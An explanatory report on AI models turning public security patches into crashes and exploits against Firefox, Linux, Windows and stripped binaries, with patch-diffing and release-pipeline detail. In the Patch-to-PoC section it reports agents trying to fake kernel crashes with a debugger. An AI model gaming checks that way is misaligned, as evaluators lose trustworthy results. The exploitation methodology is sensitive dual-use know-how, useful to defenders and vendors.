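# How AI that finds software flaws changes secure release, updating and packaging

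## How does software reach a user's machine, and where can it be attacked?

Developers keep correcting mistakes in most programs after people install them, and send out the corrections in new versions. Some of these mistakes are security flaws, or vulnerabilities, which let an outsider read data, run code or gain privileges that the owner never granted. A change that repairs a flaw is called a fix, or patch. A release pipeline is the series of automated steps that turns source code into a published, installable package. AI models can now read a fix and work out the flaw behind it, and AI agents, which run commands by themselves, do part of the work inside the pipeline.

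Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, is a convenient example because Mozilla develops it in the open and documents nearly every step. Most other products go through the same stages, though the details differ.

### The route of one fix

A security fix at Mozilla begins when somebody finds a flaw and files it as security-sensitive in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker. Outsiders can then see only the report's ID number. According to Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs*, the report usually stays private for about six months and a couple of releases, so that most users have updated before the details become public.

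A developer writes the fix, a colleague reviews it, and the developer commits it, which records the change in the source repository, the shared store of the program's code and history. Firefox's repository is public, so anyone can read the changed lines, the commit message, the comments in the code and any test added to show that the flaw is gone. The test can be the most revealing part because it often contains an input that triggers the flaw. Outsiders watch these commits to spot security patches, and Mozilla's *Security Bug Life Cycle* mentions both documented and suspected cases for Firefox.

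The commit triggers a CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery) service, which automatically builds and tests the program whenever something changes. Building includes compiling, which translates source code into machine code. The files produced for others to install, such as programs, packages, installers and firmware images, are called artifacts. Mozilla, for example, builds Firefox in several channels. Nightly comes out every twelve hours from the newest code, Beta three times a week, and Release, the version most people have, every two weeks. According to Mozilla's *Pocket Guide*, a change normally enters Nightly, moves to Beta at the next fortnightly merge and spends two weeks there before reaching Release. Release managers can copy an urgent fix straight into the later channels, and in an emergency Mozilla can issue an unscheduled release, which its staff call a chemspill.

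The pipeline signs the artifacts before publication. A digital signature is a short piece of data computed from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The next step is to upload the artifacts. Mozilla's *Update Implementation* explains that Firefox installers go to the website and update files go to an update server called Balrog. Code libraries, which other programmers build into their own products, usually go to a package registry such as npm or PyPI. Their developers upload them with a publishing credential, a token or key that lets its holder release a new version under the project's name.

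On the user's machine, an update client, the part of the program that handles updates, periodically checks the server for a newer version. Its request includes the installed version and some system details, and Mozilla's server returns a link to the right file. The client downloads the file in the background and checks it. The update can't be installed until the browser restarts, because the running browser is still using the files that the update replaces. Firefox shortens the wait at restart by preparing an updated copy in a separate directory and swapping it in at the next launch. Mozilla's *Application Update Concepts* calls this preparation staging. The old code keeps running until that launch, even if the update downloaded promptly. Mozilla also staggers the rollout, offering a new Firefox version to 25% of Release users on a Tuesday and to the rest that Thursday.

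### What an attacker can gain on the way

An attacker can gain four different things along this route, and everything that follows falls under one of them.

- Knowledge of the flaw. The published fix is a description of a mistake that most machines still contain, and it costs nothing to read.
- The right to publish. Whoever holds a publishing credential, or controls the build service, can send out malicious code as a genuine release. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an industry framework for protecting software supply chains, lists real cases of both. At SolarWinds an attacker planted an implant in the build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build. At Codecov an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place from which users downloaded directly.
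- Control of the updater. An update client exists to fetch code and install it, often with high privileges. An attacker who can make it accept a false update, or keep a true one from it, needs no flaw in the program itself.
- Whatever is valuable inside the installed program. The user has a full copy, and so does the attacker, who can search it at leisure for keys, passwords, internal addresses and further flaws.

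### Zero-days, N-days and the patch gap

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maintainers have a fix. An N-day is a flaw that is publicly known or fixed but still present on machines that have not been updated. People use both terms loosely. In an email to colleagues, a Mozilla security engineer who signs as tom defined an N-day more narrowly, as a known flaw whose fix has not yet shipped to users, but acknowledged that others use the term for flaws whose patches users have not installed. The broader sense is more useful here because in both cases the attacker can study a fix that the target does not have.

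The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its installation on a given machine. The vendor half lasts until the fix is released, and the user half lasts from release to installation. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic, describes experiments on past patches, including the fix for a flaw that Mozilla repaired in Firefox 148. Mozilla released that version on 24 February 2026, when the fix had been public for 18 days, since about 6 February. Those 18 days are the vendor half. A user who left the browser open until 3 March and then restarted it would have added a user half of seven days, and would have run the flawed code for 25 days after the fix became public.

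Eighteen days was typical for Firefox at the time; the median for the 18 fixes in the study was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved from a four-week to a two-week release cycle, starting with Firefox 155 on 1 September 2026. One reason it gives in *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) is to get fixes to users sooner.

With closed-source software, the vendor's half of the delay nearly disappears, because outsiders first see the fix when the update comes out. The user's half can still be long. Xiao and colleagues report that Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11. They regard it as one of the faster arrangements.

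### From a crash to a working attack

Attackers use the patch gap by patch diffing, comparing a program before and after a fix to find the flaw that the fix repairs. This can produce a proof of concept (PoC) or an exploit. A PoC is an input that triggers the flaw on demand, usually crashing the program, but does not yet give the attacker control of anything. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw to read data, run code or gain privileges.

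Triggering a flaw is much easier than completing an exploit. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the compiled old and new versions of real programs in 100 tasks. The best agent triggered the flaw in 88 of them and completed an exploit in 20. A report that somebody "turned a patch into an attack" could mean either, so readers need to check which one they built. An argument in 2008 centred on the same ambiguity.

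### The assumption of expert-weeks

Monthly update days, rollouts spread over several weeks and long test periods all assume, as Xiao and colleagues put it, that turning a patch into an attack takes experts weeks and that there are few such experts. If that is true, a vendor can publish a fix and count on most machines installing it before anyone can attack the rest. The assumption has lasted a long time, but its history supports it less than that suggests.

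*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes how to generate an attack automatically by comparing a program with its patched version. Programmers often repair a flaw by adding a missing check. The new check shows where the flaw is, and an input that fails it is probably an attack on the old version. In the paper's main example, a program reads a 32-bit number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and sets aside that many bytes of memory. For the largest inputs, the sum wraps round to 0 or 2, so the program sets aside far too little. The fix is one line that tests whether the sum is larger than the input. Of some four billion possible inputs, only three fail the test: 2³² − 3, 2³² − 2 and 2³² − 1. Trying inputs at random would almost never find one of them, but a constraint solver, a program that finds values meeting stated conditions,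 can derive them from the added line. The method then runs the candidate input on the old version to confirm that it does harm.

The method worked on five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and in one case in under 30 seconds. The researchers knew of no public exploit for three of the five flaws. At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of the machines that used Windows Update to contact it, so the researchers concluded that whoever received a patch early could attack machines still waiting for it. They suggested disguising the changes in a patch, spreading patches faster by having users' machines pass them to each other, or sending patches out encrypted and releasing the short key once everyone had the file.

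Errata Security, a firm that analysed patches professionally, called the paper overstated in its reply, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008). By "exploit" the researchers meant any input that broke a chosen safety rule, and several of their first results only crashed or froze the target. Errata listed five steps in turning a patch into a working attack: find the meaningful differences, find values that fail the new check, build a file or network message that reaches that part of the program, turn the error into control of the target, and adapt the result to each version of the target. The researchers had automated the second step, which in Errata's experience seldom took more than a couple of minutes. This criticism seems mostly fair. The researchers did achieve control in some cases, by launching the attack repeatedly, but they generally began with a web page, image or network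 message that already reached the relevant code, so they did much of the third step by hand.

Errata's reply did not support the old assumption, though. It said that when a major flaw was patched, somebody probably had a working exploit within 24 hours, and that Errata itself built one a couple of times a month. Experts were scarce, but they did not need weeks to exploit the most important flaws.

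Two later incidents did much to convince defenders that attacks follow patches by weeks. The first was WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks files and demands payment) that spread by itself from one Windows machine to the next. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch on 14 March. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* pointed out at the time that the exploit came from the US National Security Agency. It had been stolen and had been on the open internet since 14 April, so nobody had needed those 59 days to work it out from the patch. WannaCry is therefore evidence about the user half of the gap, the time users take to install a patch. In England's health service, most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched, according to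 the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Nobody had installed the patch on them, although the service's IT body had sent critical alerts in March and April.

Citrix Bleed was a 2023 flaw in NetScaler, a network device that many organisations use for remote access. Citrix published the fix on 10 October, and the security firm Assetnote published a working exploit on 24 October. Assetnote's *Citrix Bleed* (2023) describes how its researchers diffed the patch by hand. They found roughly 50 changed functions, went through them one by one, and noticed that the fix had added the same missing check to two of them. This took at most two weeks. But Mandiant's *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023) dates the first attacks to late August, so the flaw had been a zero-day for over a month before it became an N-day. The two weeks therefore measure only the time between the fix and a public exploit.

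Broader counts give the assumption little more support. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), a study from the security firm Mandiant, examined 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019. Attackers had used most of them as zero-days. They first exploited 42% after the patch, two of them within hours. Xiao and colleagues cite this study as showing that 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit, but its percentages imply that attackers exploited about 16 of the 25 within a month. The 25 are 42% of the 60 flaws, and the 16 are the 12% exploited in the first week plus the 15% exploited in the rest of the first month. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* reports that Mandiant's average time to exploitation also fell, from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 in 2020 and early 2021, before language models could have had much to do with it.

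The shortage of expert labour probably did protect the many lesser flaws. A team that could take apart two patches a month would choose the two most promising, and hundreds of others went unstudied because nobody had the time. That protection depends on expert labour being expensive, but in Anthropic's measurements the work took only hours for some patches. Mozilla has already stopped relying on that protection. Its *Security Bug Approval Process* used to treat disguising a fix as an effective defence, but now says that AI tools can analyse most fixes unaided and that the main protection for users is to ship the fix as quickly as possible.

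## How quickly can AI turn a public source-code fix into an attack?

In 2026 several groups of researchers gave AI models source-code fixes from open-source projects and timed them. Crashing the unfixed program typically took minutes. Taking control of Firefox's JavaScript engine took at least an hour, and building a web page that stole files from an up-to-date Firefox took 12 to 48 hours.

### From the changed lines to an attack

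An attacker who watches a public repository must first pick out the security fixes. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, report that the Linux kernel receives more than 200 commits a day, and developers often word security fixes to look like routine maintenance. Once the attacker has found a fix, the changed lines narrow the search from millions of lines of code to a few. An added check can reveal the flaw, as it did in the 2008 work. So can a delay in releasing a block of memory, which probably means the program had kept using that memory after releasing it. Models can sometimes find a flaw with less information than that. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found one from a rough idea of what it concerned.

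Next, the attacker has to trigger the flaw by working backwards from the changed lines to something an outsider controls, such as a script on a web page. An AI agent does this much as a person would. It writes a test input, runs it on the old version, reads the crash report and tries again.

The attacker must then turn the crash into control of the program. Most of the flaws in these experiments corrupt memory, and the attacker has to arrange the program's memory so that the error overwrites something useful. Attackers usually first gain the ability to read and change chosen parts of memory, then use it to run their own code.

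Even then, other protections may stop the attack. Firefox handles web pages in a sandbox, a process with very limited access to the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that an attacker needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape from it. A fix for a flaw in page handling therefore reveals only one of the two flaws needed for a full attack.

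### Linux: from fix to crash

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents locate and trigger flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They used 100 flaws from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for kernel exploits, so people had already exploited all 100. For each flaw, the agent received the commit that fixed it, including the commit message, and a virtual machine running the kernel from one commit earlier. The agent could search the source code, run programs and inspect the kernel with a debugger, but had no internet access. The kernel included a checker that immediately reports illegal memory accesses.

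A run succeeded if the agent's program crashed the kernel. The researchers checked the stronger model's successes by hand to confirm that the crashes came from the right flaw. They also found four cases where an agent tried to fake a crash by using the debugger to alter the kernel, and counted those as failures.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max succeeded on 56 of the 100 flaws in a single run, and GPT-5.1 Codex, set to reason for less time, succeeded on 47. The stronger model's successes took 12 minutes and cost $2.49 on average. In a second run it succeeded on 52, including some it had missed the first time. Further attempts at the remaining flaws raised its total to 64, after which more attempts added none. SyzDirect, the best earlier automated tool, generates huge numbers of test inputs and steers them towards the changed code. It had triggered 42 of 100 flaws in a different set, taking nearly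 12 hours on average. The researchers could still rebuild 85 of those flaws, and the agent triggered 57 of them in about 17 minutes each.

The models might have seen public write-ups of some of the KernelCTF flaws in training, but this doesn't seem to explain much of their success. The stronger model succeeded on 59% of the flaws fixed before its training data ended and 52% of those fixed afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

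The agents did much worse on race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when two operations overlap with particular timing. The stronger model triggered 7 of the 24 race conditions, compared with 49 of the 76 other flaws. Pu and colleagues also examined 13 flaws that no agent triggered, and found that the agent had misunderstood the flaw in eight of them. In one, the fix and its message mentioned only one kind of kernel object, but the memory error affected a related kind, so the agents spent their effort on the wrong object.

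Removing the commit messages lowered the stronger model's score from 56 to 39. Thirteen of the messages had never acknowledged a triggerable flaw, and the model succeeded on six of those 13 with or without the message. A bland message therefore hinders the agent but does not reliably stop it. The test understates how much a bland message can hinder an attacker, because the agent already knew that the commit repaired a security flaw.

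These models date from 2025, so their scores are best treated as a minimum for what newer models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and built 948 working exploits that raise an attacker's privileges, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*.

### Firefox's JavaScript engine: from crash to control

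Pu and colleagues went no further than a crash, but Xiao and colleagues went on to exploits in the Firefox half of their June 2026 study (the other half concerned Windows, whose source code is private). They chose 18 fixes to SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Fifteen shipped in Firefox 148 and three in Firefox 149. SpiderMonkey runs code from every site a user visits, and attackers who break into browsers most often start there. It is also easy to test separately from the rest of the browser, which is why Anthropic's earlier bug-hunting work with Mozilla began there.

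Each model worked in an isolated Linux environment with a command line and a text editor. It received:

- the public code changes, without the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the fix
- the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating
- two copies of the engine, one from the release before the fix and one from the release containing it.

The AI had no internet access and was not given Mozilla's security advisory or anything else from the private bug report, including the original reporter's crashing input.

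The researchers gave each of six models three trials per flaw, with a limit of three million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per trial. The grading program ran each submitted PoC on both copies of the engine and accepted it only if it crashed the old one and left the new one running, which ruled out crashes from unrelated flaws. For every flaw with a successful PoC, each model had three more trials to turn the crash into an exploit. To pass, the exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript cannot normally reach, and it had to work only on the old copy.

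Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws. The first was ready in about 12 minutes, 13 were ready within 40 minutes, and all 14 were ready after roughly three hours. The model then built eight exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

The older models came fairly close to Mythos Preview on crashes but not on exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 produced two PoCs and no exploits. Opus 4.8 produced 11 PoCs but only two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one exploit each. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. In 50 trials per flaw, it triggered seven of the flaws every time, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each did so for only one.

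Anyone running Mythos Preview on the day of the commit could have had the fastest exploit almost 18 days before Firefox 148 delivered the fix to users. This timeline is a reconstruction, because the researchers used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the flaws became public after the models' training data ended, which would rule out memorised answers, but Xiao and colleagues state this only for the Windows flaws. The times are the fastest of three trials, which seems a reasonable measure of the threat because an attacker can run several at once and needs only one to work.

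The larger limitation is the target, because the researchers attacked the engine as a standalone program rather than inside Firefox. The exploits therefore never had to escape the browser's sandbox, which would have confined the same code to the process that handles web pages. The two copies of the engine were also diagnostic builds containing AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program at its first illegal memory access and reports where it happened. AddressSanitizer makes a crash easier to recognise and diagnose, but it also changes how the program arranges its memory, so an exploit for such a build would probably need reworking before it could run against the Firefox that people use.

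The model did not have Mozilla's test for the fix, which a real attacker might have because these tests are sometimes public. But it did have information that outsiders lack on the day of a commit, namely that the change was a security fix and how serious Mozilla considered the flaw.

### The whole of Firefox

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, removed most of that help and attacked the complete browser. They used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say its ability to build complete exploits is similar to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected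 defenders. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry rates it as about equal to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

The targets were the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October: 156.0, 157.0 and 158.0, and a small update to each. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of Epoch's full report, describes the method. For each version, GLM 5.3 received the browser, a few simple tools and everything public up to the day of release. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, then did not intervene. The model worked out which commits were security fixes, chose which flaws to use and planned the attack. The goal was a web page that would read a file on the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

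GLM 5.3 achieved this against all six versions. It had up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took about 12. In one attempt, it found a forthcoming fix for a memory error and used the error to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's protections still blocked access to the file, so it added more stages to the attack. It diagnosed crashes and dropped approaches that failed, until visiting the page was enough to give the attack access to the file.

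Mozilla was by then releasing a version about once a week. The model used only what was public on a version's release day, which included fixes already in the repository for later versions. An attacker who started that day could have finished within two days, and would typically have had several more days before the next version appeared.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment, built to keep later information from the model. A real attacker would also have some set-up costs, but wouldn't need the offline copy.

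Every attack on the most recent versions combined a publicly fixed flaw (an N-day) with an unpublished one (a zero-day), so the result is not purely about public fixes. The Russian news item *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) identifies the zero-day as the way out of the isolated page process, and KIberblick reports that the model rediscovered it by itself in each attempt. The six successes are not independent results, since several used the same escape route and neighbouring versions share most of their code. Mozilla fixed the zero-day in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Epoch's researchers expect this to make similar attacks substantially harder, but it is not known whether GLM 5.3 could find another way out.

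A similar effort against Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model did build five working exploit chains in laboratory tests, with Chrome among the targets. Anthropic reported the flaws and the vendors have since patched them, so the model was probably finding new flaws rather than working from published fixes.

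### How close the tests come to a real attack

| | Linux kernel | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Whole Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM 5.3 |
| Who chose the fix | The researchers | The researchers | The model |
| What counted as success | A crash | Reading a secret file from the standalone engine | A web page that steals a file |
| Result | 56 of 100 flaws in one run | 8 of 18 flaws, three trials at each stage | All 6 versions |
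| Time | 12 minutes on average | Just under an hour at best | 12 hours at best |
| Main part missing | Control of the machine | The sandbox and a normal build | Real victims |

The success rates in the table measure different things. The Linux and JavaScript tests measured how often a model could exploit a fix that somebody else had chosen. But a real attacker can pick the easiest fix and needs only one good attack per version. Only Epoch's test measured success under those conditions, so it is the best evidence in the table of the danger to Firefox users, even though it covers just six closely related versions.

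None of the three tests covered the other steps of a criminal campaign, which Xiao and colleagues say include finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. A laboratory exploit that works on one known configuration may also fail on the varied machines people own.

None of them shows what share of ordinary fixes an attacker could use, either. *Patch-to-PoC* came closer in November 2026. The researchers started with 152 publicly listed Linux flaws from a 33-month period, after filtering out those that seemed irrelevant to Android phones or unlikely to corrupt or leak memory. Using publicly available models and no ready-made proof-of-concept code, their system triggered 38 of the flaws from an ordinary Android app and turned 17 into exploits that took full control of the phone's system with the normal defences switched on. The researchers checked each exploit on a freshly started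 virtual phone that the agent could not access.

The successful cases took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321. When the researchers adapted exploits to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, 12 of 14 trials succeeded. The attacker would still have to persuade someone to install the app.

About one candidate flaw in nine therefore yielded a working exploit. That is a much lower rate than in the other tests, but an attacker has far longer to use the exploit. Among the 17 flaws, the fixes that reached these Pixel phones during the study took a median of 181 days to arrive. Shehada and Qian found that 64% of the Pixel system images they examined contained at least one of the 17 flaws when Google released them, even though the flaw was already public.

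## Does shipping only compiled code hide the flaw?

Much commercial software, including Windows, reaches users only as compiled files, or binaries, so outsiders can't read the source code of a fix, but they can compare the old and new binaries. In 2026 experiments, AI agents working from binaries triggered most of the flaws researchers gave them and turned some into working exploits.

### What compilation removes

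A line of source code might test whether `packet_length` is greater than `buffer_size`, with a comment above it explaining why. The compiler turns that line into one instruction that compares two numbers and another that jumps elsewhere depending on the result. The names and the comment disappear. So do the types, which record whether a value is a length, a character or an address, and much of the program's visible structure, such as its division into source files. The comparison stays because the processor must carry it out, so a fix that adds a missing check leaves a trace in the binary.

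Attackers and defenders use the same tools to recover some of what is lost. A disassembler lists the processor's instructions in readable form. A decompiler reconstructs something close to source code, with invented names. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, labels a nameless function with its address, as in FUN_00135000. Because the reconstruction can contain mistakes, an agent also has to run the program and check what it has read, as Wijayadi and colleagues point out.

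Some vendors make this easier by publishing debug symbols, files that link addresses in the binary to the original function names. Microsoft publishes them for Windows so that other developers can diagnose crashes. A binary without such names is called stripped.

### Comparing two versions

McIntosh (2023), who wrote the comparison tool Ghidriff, lists eight steps in the usual procedure, several of which are file handling. The essential ones are these:

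1. Obtain the binary from just before the fix and the one that contains it.
2. Analyse each one separately, to find where its functions begin and end and how the blocks of instructions inside each function connect.
3. Match each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one.
4. Set aside the functions that are identical and study those that changed, appeared or disappeared.

The third step is the hardest. If both versions have symbols, the tool can begin by pairing functions with the same name, one of the rules in Ghidra's *Version Tracking Program Correlators*. Otherwise it has to compare the code itself. One of Ghidra's methods scores two functions by how closely their control flow (the order in which instructions can run) and data flow (how values pass between them) match. According to clearbluejar's *Binary Similarity BSIM*, a score of 0 means roughly as many differences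 as similarities, and two large identical functions score about 100. Some matches remain doubtful, and *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff* (2026) ignores any with a confidence below 95%.

Comparing the old and new binaries usually gives a noisy result, because a small change to the source can alter many parts of the binary. Compiler settings add more differences, and *ReGraph* (2025) reports that the widely used tool BinDiff performs very poorly when only one of the two files is stripped. *Sift or Get Off the PoC* (2025) describes a patch with 2,197 changed functions. A language model compared these functions, alone and in pairs where one called the other, with the public advisory. The first round left 254 of the 2,713 candidates, so an advisory can greatly reduce how much code an analyst has to read.

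Even choosing the right files to compare can go wrong. In *The Mythos We Have At Home*, Holmwood (2026) describes a system he built to analyse Microsoft's monthly updates. The update he chose listed almost 27,000 files. A model used the advisory to pick the most likely one, and Ghidriff then reported 3,544 modified functions in it. A day after publishing, Holmwood discovered that his software had compared the file with the wrong older version. This mistake probably inflated the count, and he had to withdraw his claim about which flaw his agent had exploited. But the whole experiment cost him only about $300 in model fees, plus a subscription.

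### Finding the fix without an advisory

In *Patch2Vuln*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether a model could find the security change from the binaries alone. They used 20 security updates to packages in Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and five control pairs of package versions with no security fix between them. Ubuntu's source code is public, but the model saw neither the source nor any advisory. A fixed pipeline compared each pair using Ghidriff and ranked the changed functions by signs of a security fix, such as a new length check before a copy. It then gave the top candidates to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model wrote an assessment, chose test inputs for the pipeline to run on both versions, and revised the assessment based on the results.

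The model located the security fix in 10 of the 20 updates and identified an acceptable type of flaw in 11. In seven of the 10 failures to locate the fix, the model never received the right code. In six of those, the pipeline's list of changed functions omitted the one that mattered. The list was empty in five of the six, and in the sixth the two versions were so different that 496 functions had changed. In the seventh case, the pipeline listed the right function but failed to pass on its code. The model's own errors caused the other three failures.

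The model also did not report a flaw in any of the five controls, correctly answering "unknown" for each. Two were easy because the old and new files were identical, but the other three had 20, 303 and 727 changed functions. But it gave the same answer for at least eight of the real security updates, so general caution may partly explain its success on the controls.

David and Gervais produced no working exploit because they had ruled out writing one from the start, and their tests caused no crashes. The closest result came from tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic. When given an oversized filter file, the old version reported that it had expected a negative number of bytes, while the new version rejected the file as too large. That difference confirmed where one of the fixes was but did not show that an attacker could take control.

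### Windows: 18 crashes and eight exploits

In the Windows half of their study, Xiao and colleagues gave their models much more help and a more ambitious goal. They chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026. All 21 let somebody who can already run programs on a machine gain higher privileges. For each flaw, the model received what an attacker could have had on the day of the patch:

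- the binaries from before and after the fix
- Microsoft's public debug symbols
- Ghidra's decompilation of the old version
- Ghidriff's function-by-function comparison
- Microsoft's advisory, which gives the type of flaw and its severity.

The model could test its ideas on a virtual machine, where its programs ran as an ordinary user. The machine ran the unfixed version of Windows, set to crash as soon as a memory error occurred. To check a result, the researchers recompiled the model's code and ran it on a fresh virtual machine. A PoC had to crash Windows, and an exploit had to give the ordinary user the privileges of SYSTEM, an account with full control. Another model then reran each attack and looked for cheating.

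Claude Mythos Preview had three attempts at each of the 21 flaws and produced PoCs for 18. The first took 31 minutes, and all 18 were ready within six hours and cost about $2,200 in total. These times exclude roughly two hours of processing in Ghidra and Ghidriff, which the researchers had done in advance. Mythos Preview also built eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues estimate that it would have finished all eight before Windows Autopatch delivered the update to any device.

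The less capable models again did much better at crashes than at exploits. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 each, but none of the three completed an exploit. Opus 4.8 came close several times. It found ways to read and write memory of its choice and to locate the kernel in memory, but could not combine these abilities into full control.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 13 of them. Most of these PoCs only crashed the machine, so they are weak evidence against ratings that concern exploitation. A complete exploit for a flaw rated "unlikely" is stronger evidence. Xiao and colleagues say that Microsoft bases its ratings on what human researchers can do and may have to revise them. Organisations that postpone patches for low-rated flaws are relying on the same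 judgement.

### Stripped programs with no advisory

Wijayadi and colleagues tested how well agents do without aids like Microsoft's symbols and advisories. They used 100 flaws from 53 open-source projects, including image, networking and cryptography software. They recompiled the old and new versions of each program, stripped the symbols from both, and withheld the source code and any description of the flaw. The typical program had about 2,800 functions. The typical update changed about 1,000 lines of source across some 30 files, so the fix was often surrounded by unrelated changes.

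As in the Firefox tests, a crash counted only if the new version survived the same input. To complete an exploit, the agent had to break into a running copy of the old program and read a secret file. The researchers read the transcripts of the successful attacks to rule out shortcuts.

| Agent and model | Triggered the flaw | Completed an exploit | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
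| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $15 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38 | 5.8 hours |

Including failed attempts, each Codex exploit cost about $140. That is far less than the $2,000 for Windows, but these were ordinary programs, compiled without the usual hardening. With hardening switched on, Codex succeeded again on only two of the 20 programs it had exploited.

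The three agents differed mainly in what they did after a crash. All three crashed Apache Arrow, a data-processing library, in the same way. Claude concluded that the error only let it read memory, and Kimi found nothing useful to overwrite. Codex rearranged its input until the program wrote a limited amount of data in the wrong place, then followed the effects of that error until it could take control.

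The researchers also measured how much the patch helped by running Codex on 20 of the tasks with and without the new version. With the new version, Codex triggered 18 flaws instead of 11 and completed five exploits instead of two, and the average cost fell from $37 to $31. In one task, Codex compared the two versions and found that the fix recalculated an address after a block of memory had grown. Without the new version, it never got beyond exploring the program in general.

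The effect on crashes looks real, though the scoring exaggerates it somewhat. An agent without the patched version might crash the program through a different flaw and get no credit, and it had no way to check whether it had found the right one. The effect on exploits is less certain, because the difference between two and five out of 20 could be due to chance.

Transcripts of the 26 successful exploits in the main test show that 17 attacked a flaw the agent had found directly from the patch. In seven others, the patch influenced the search but did not point to the flaw that the agent eventually used. In four of those seven, Codex had judged the patched flaw too weak to be useful and looked for a better one in the same old version. The remaining two transcripts showed no clear connection to the patch. GPT-5.6 classified the transcripts and had also produced 20 of the 26 exploits, so the exact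 counts deserve some caution. Still, the transcripts suggest that a patch for a minor flaw can lead an attacker to a more serious one.

Descriptions of the flaws made little difference. On 50 tasks, Codex triggered 45 flaws without a description and 43 with one, and its exploits fell from 12 to 10. Kimi improved slightly, from 32 flaws to 35 and from no exploits to one. A description can save a lot of time in a particular case. Kimi's one exploit took 2.6 hours with a description, but without one the agent spent 10.7 hours on the same task and failed. Still, a vendor who publishes vaguer advisories probably won't much hinder a strong agent that has both versions of the program.

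### Why the results differ

*Patch2Vuln*'s 10 out of 20 is well below the 88% in Wijayadi and colleagues' test, even though the second task was harder in one respect, since the agent had to trigger the flaw as well as find it. The models can't explain much of the gap, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are neighbouring versions. A more likely explanation is that *Patch2Vuln* gave its model a prepared list and no way to look beyond it, while the other agents had a command line and could make their own comparisons. Claude, for example, rarely used a dedicated comparison tool. It usually compared the text inside the two programs, then the instructions in the areas that seemed promising.

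The flaws differed too. Wijayadi and colleagues started from flaws with known crashing inputs, so they knew each one could be triggered. Some of the Ubuntu fixes guarded against extremely large inputs that a short test was unlikely to reach.

The budget also matters. On the same 20 tasks, Codex triggered six flaws and exploited none with its reasoning off, at about $2 per task. With maximum reasoning, it triggered 18 and exploited five, at $31 per task. Repeated attempts also helped. On average, a single run exploited the flaw in 12% of these tasks, and the best of three runs did so in 25%.

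Exploits were more common in the Windows experiment, at eight out of 21 flaws, even though Windows had its normal kernel protections. One reason is probably that Mythos Preview is particularly good at exploits, and the symbols and the advisory may also have helped. Another reason is the choice of flaws. Microsoft had already classified all 21 as ways to gain privileges, whereas some of the flaws in the other test may never allow more than a crash.

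### How much protection is left

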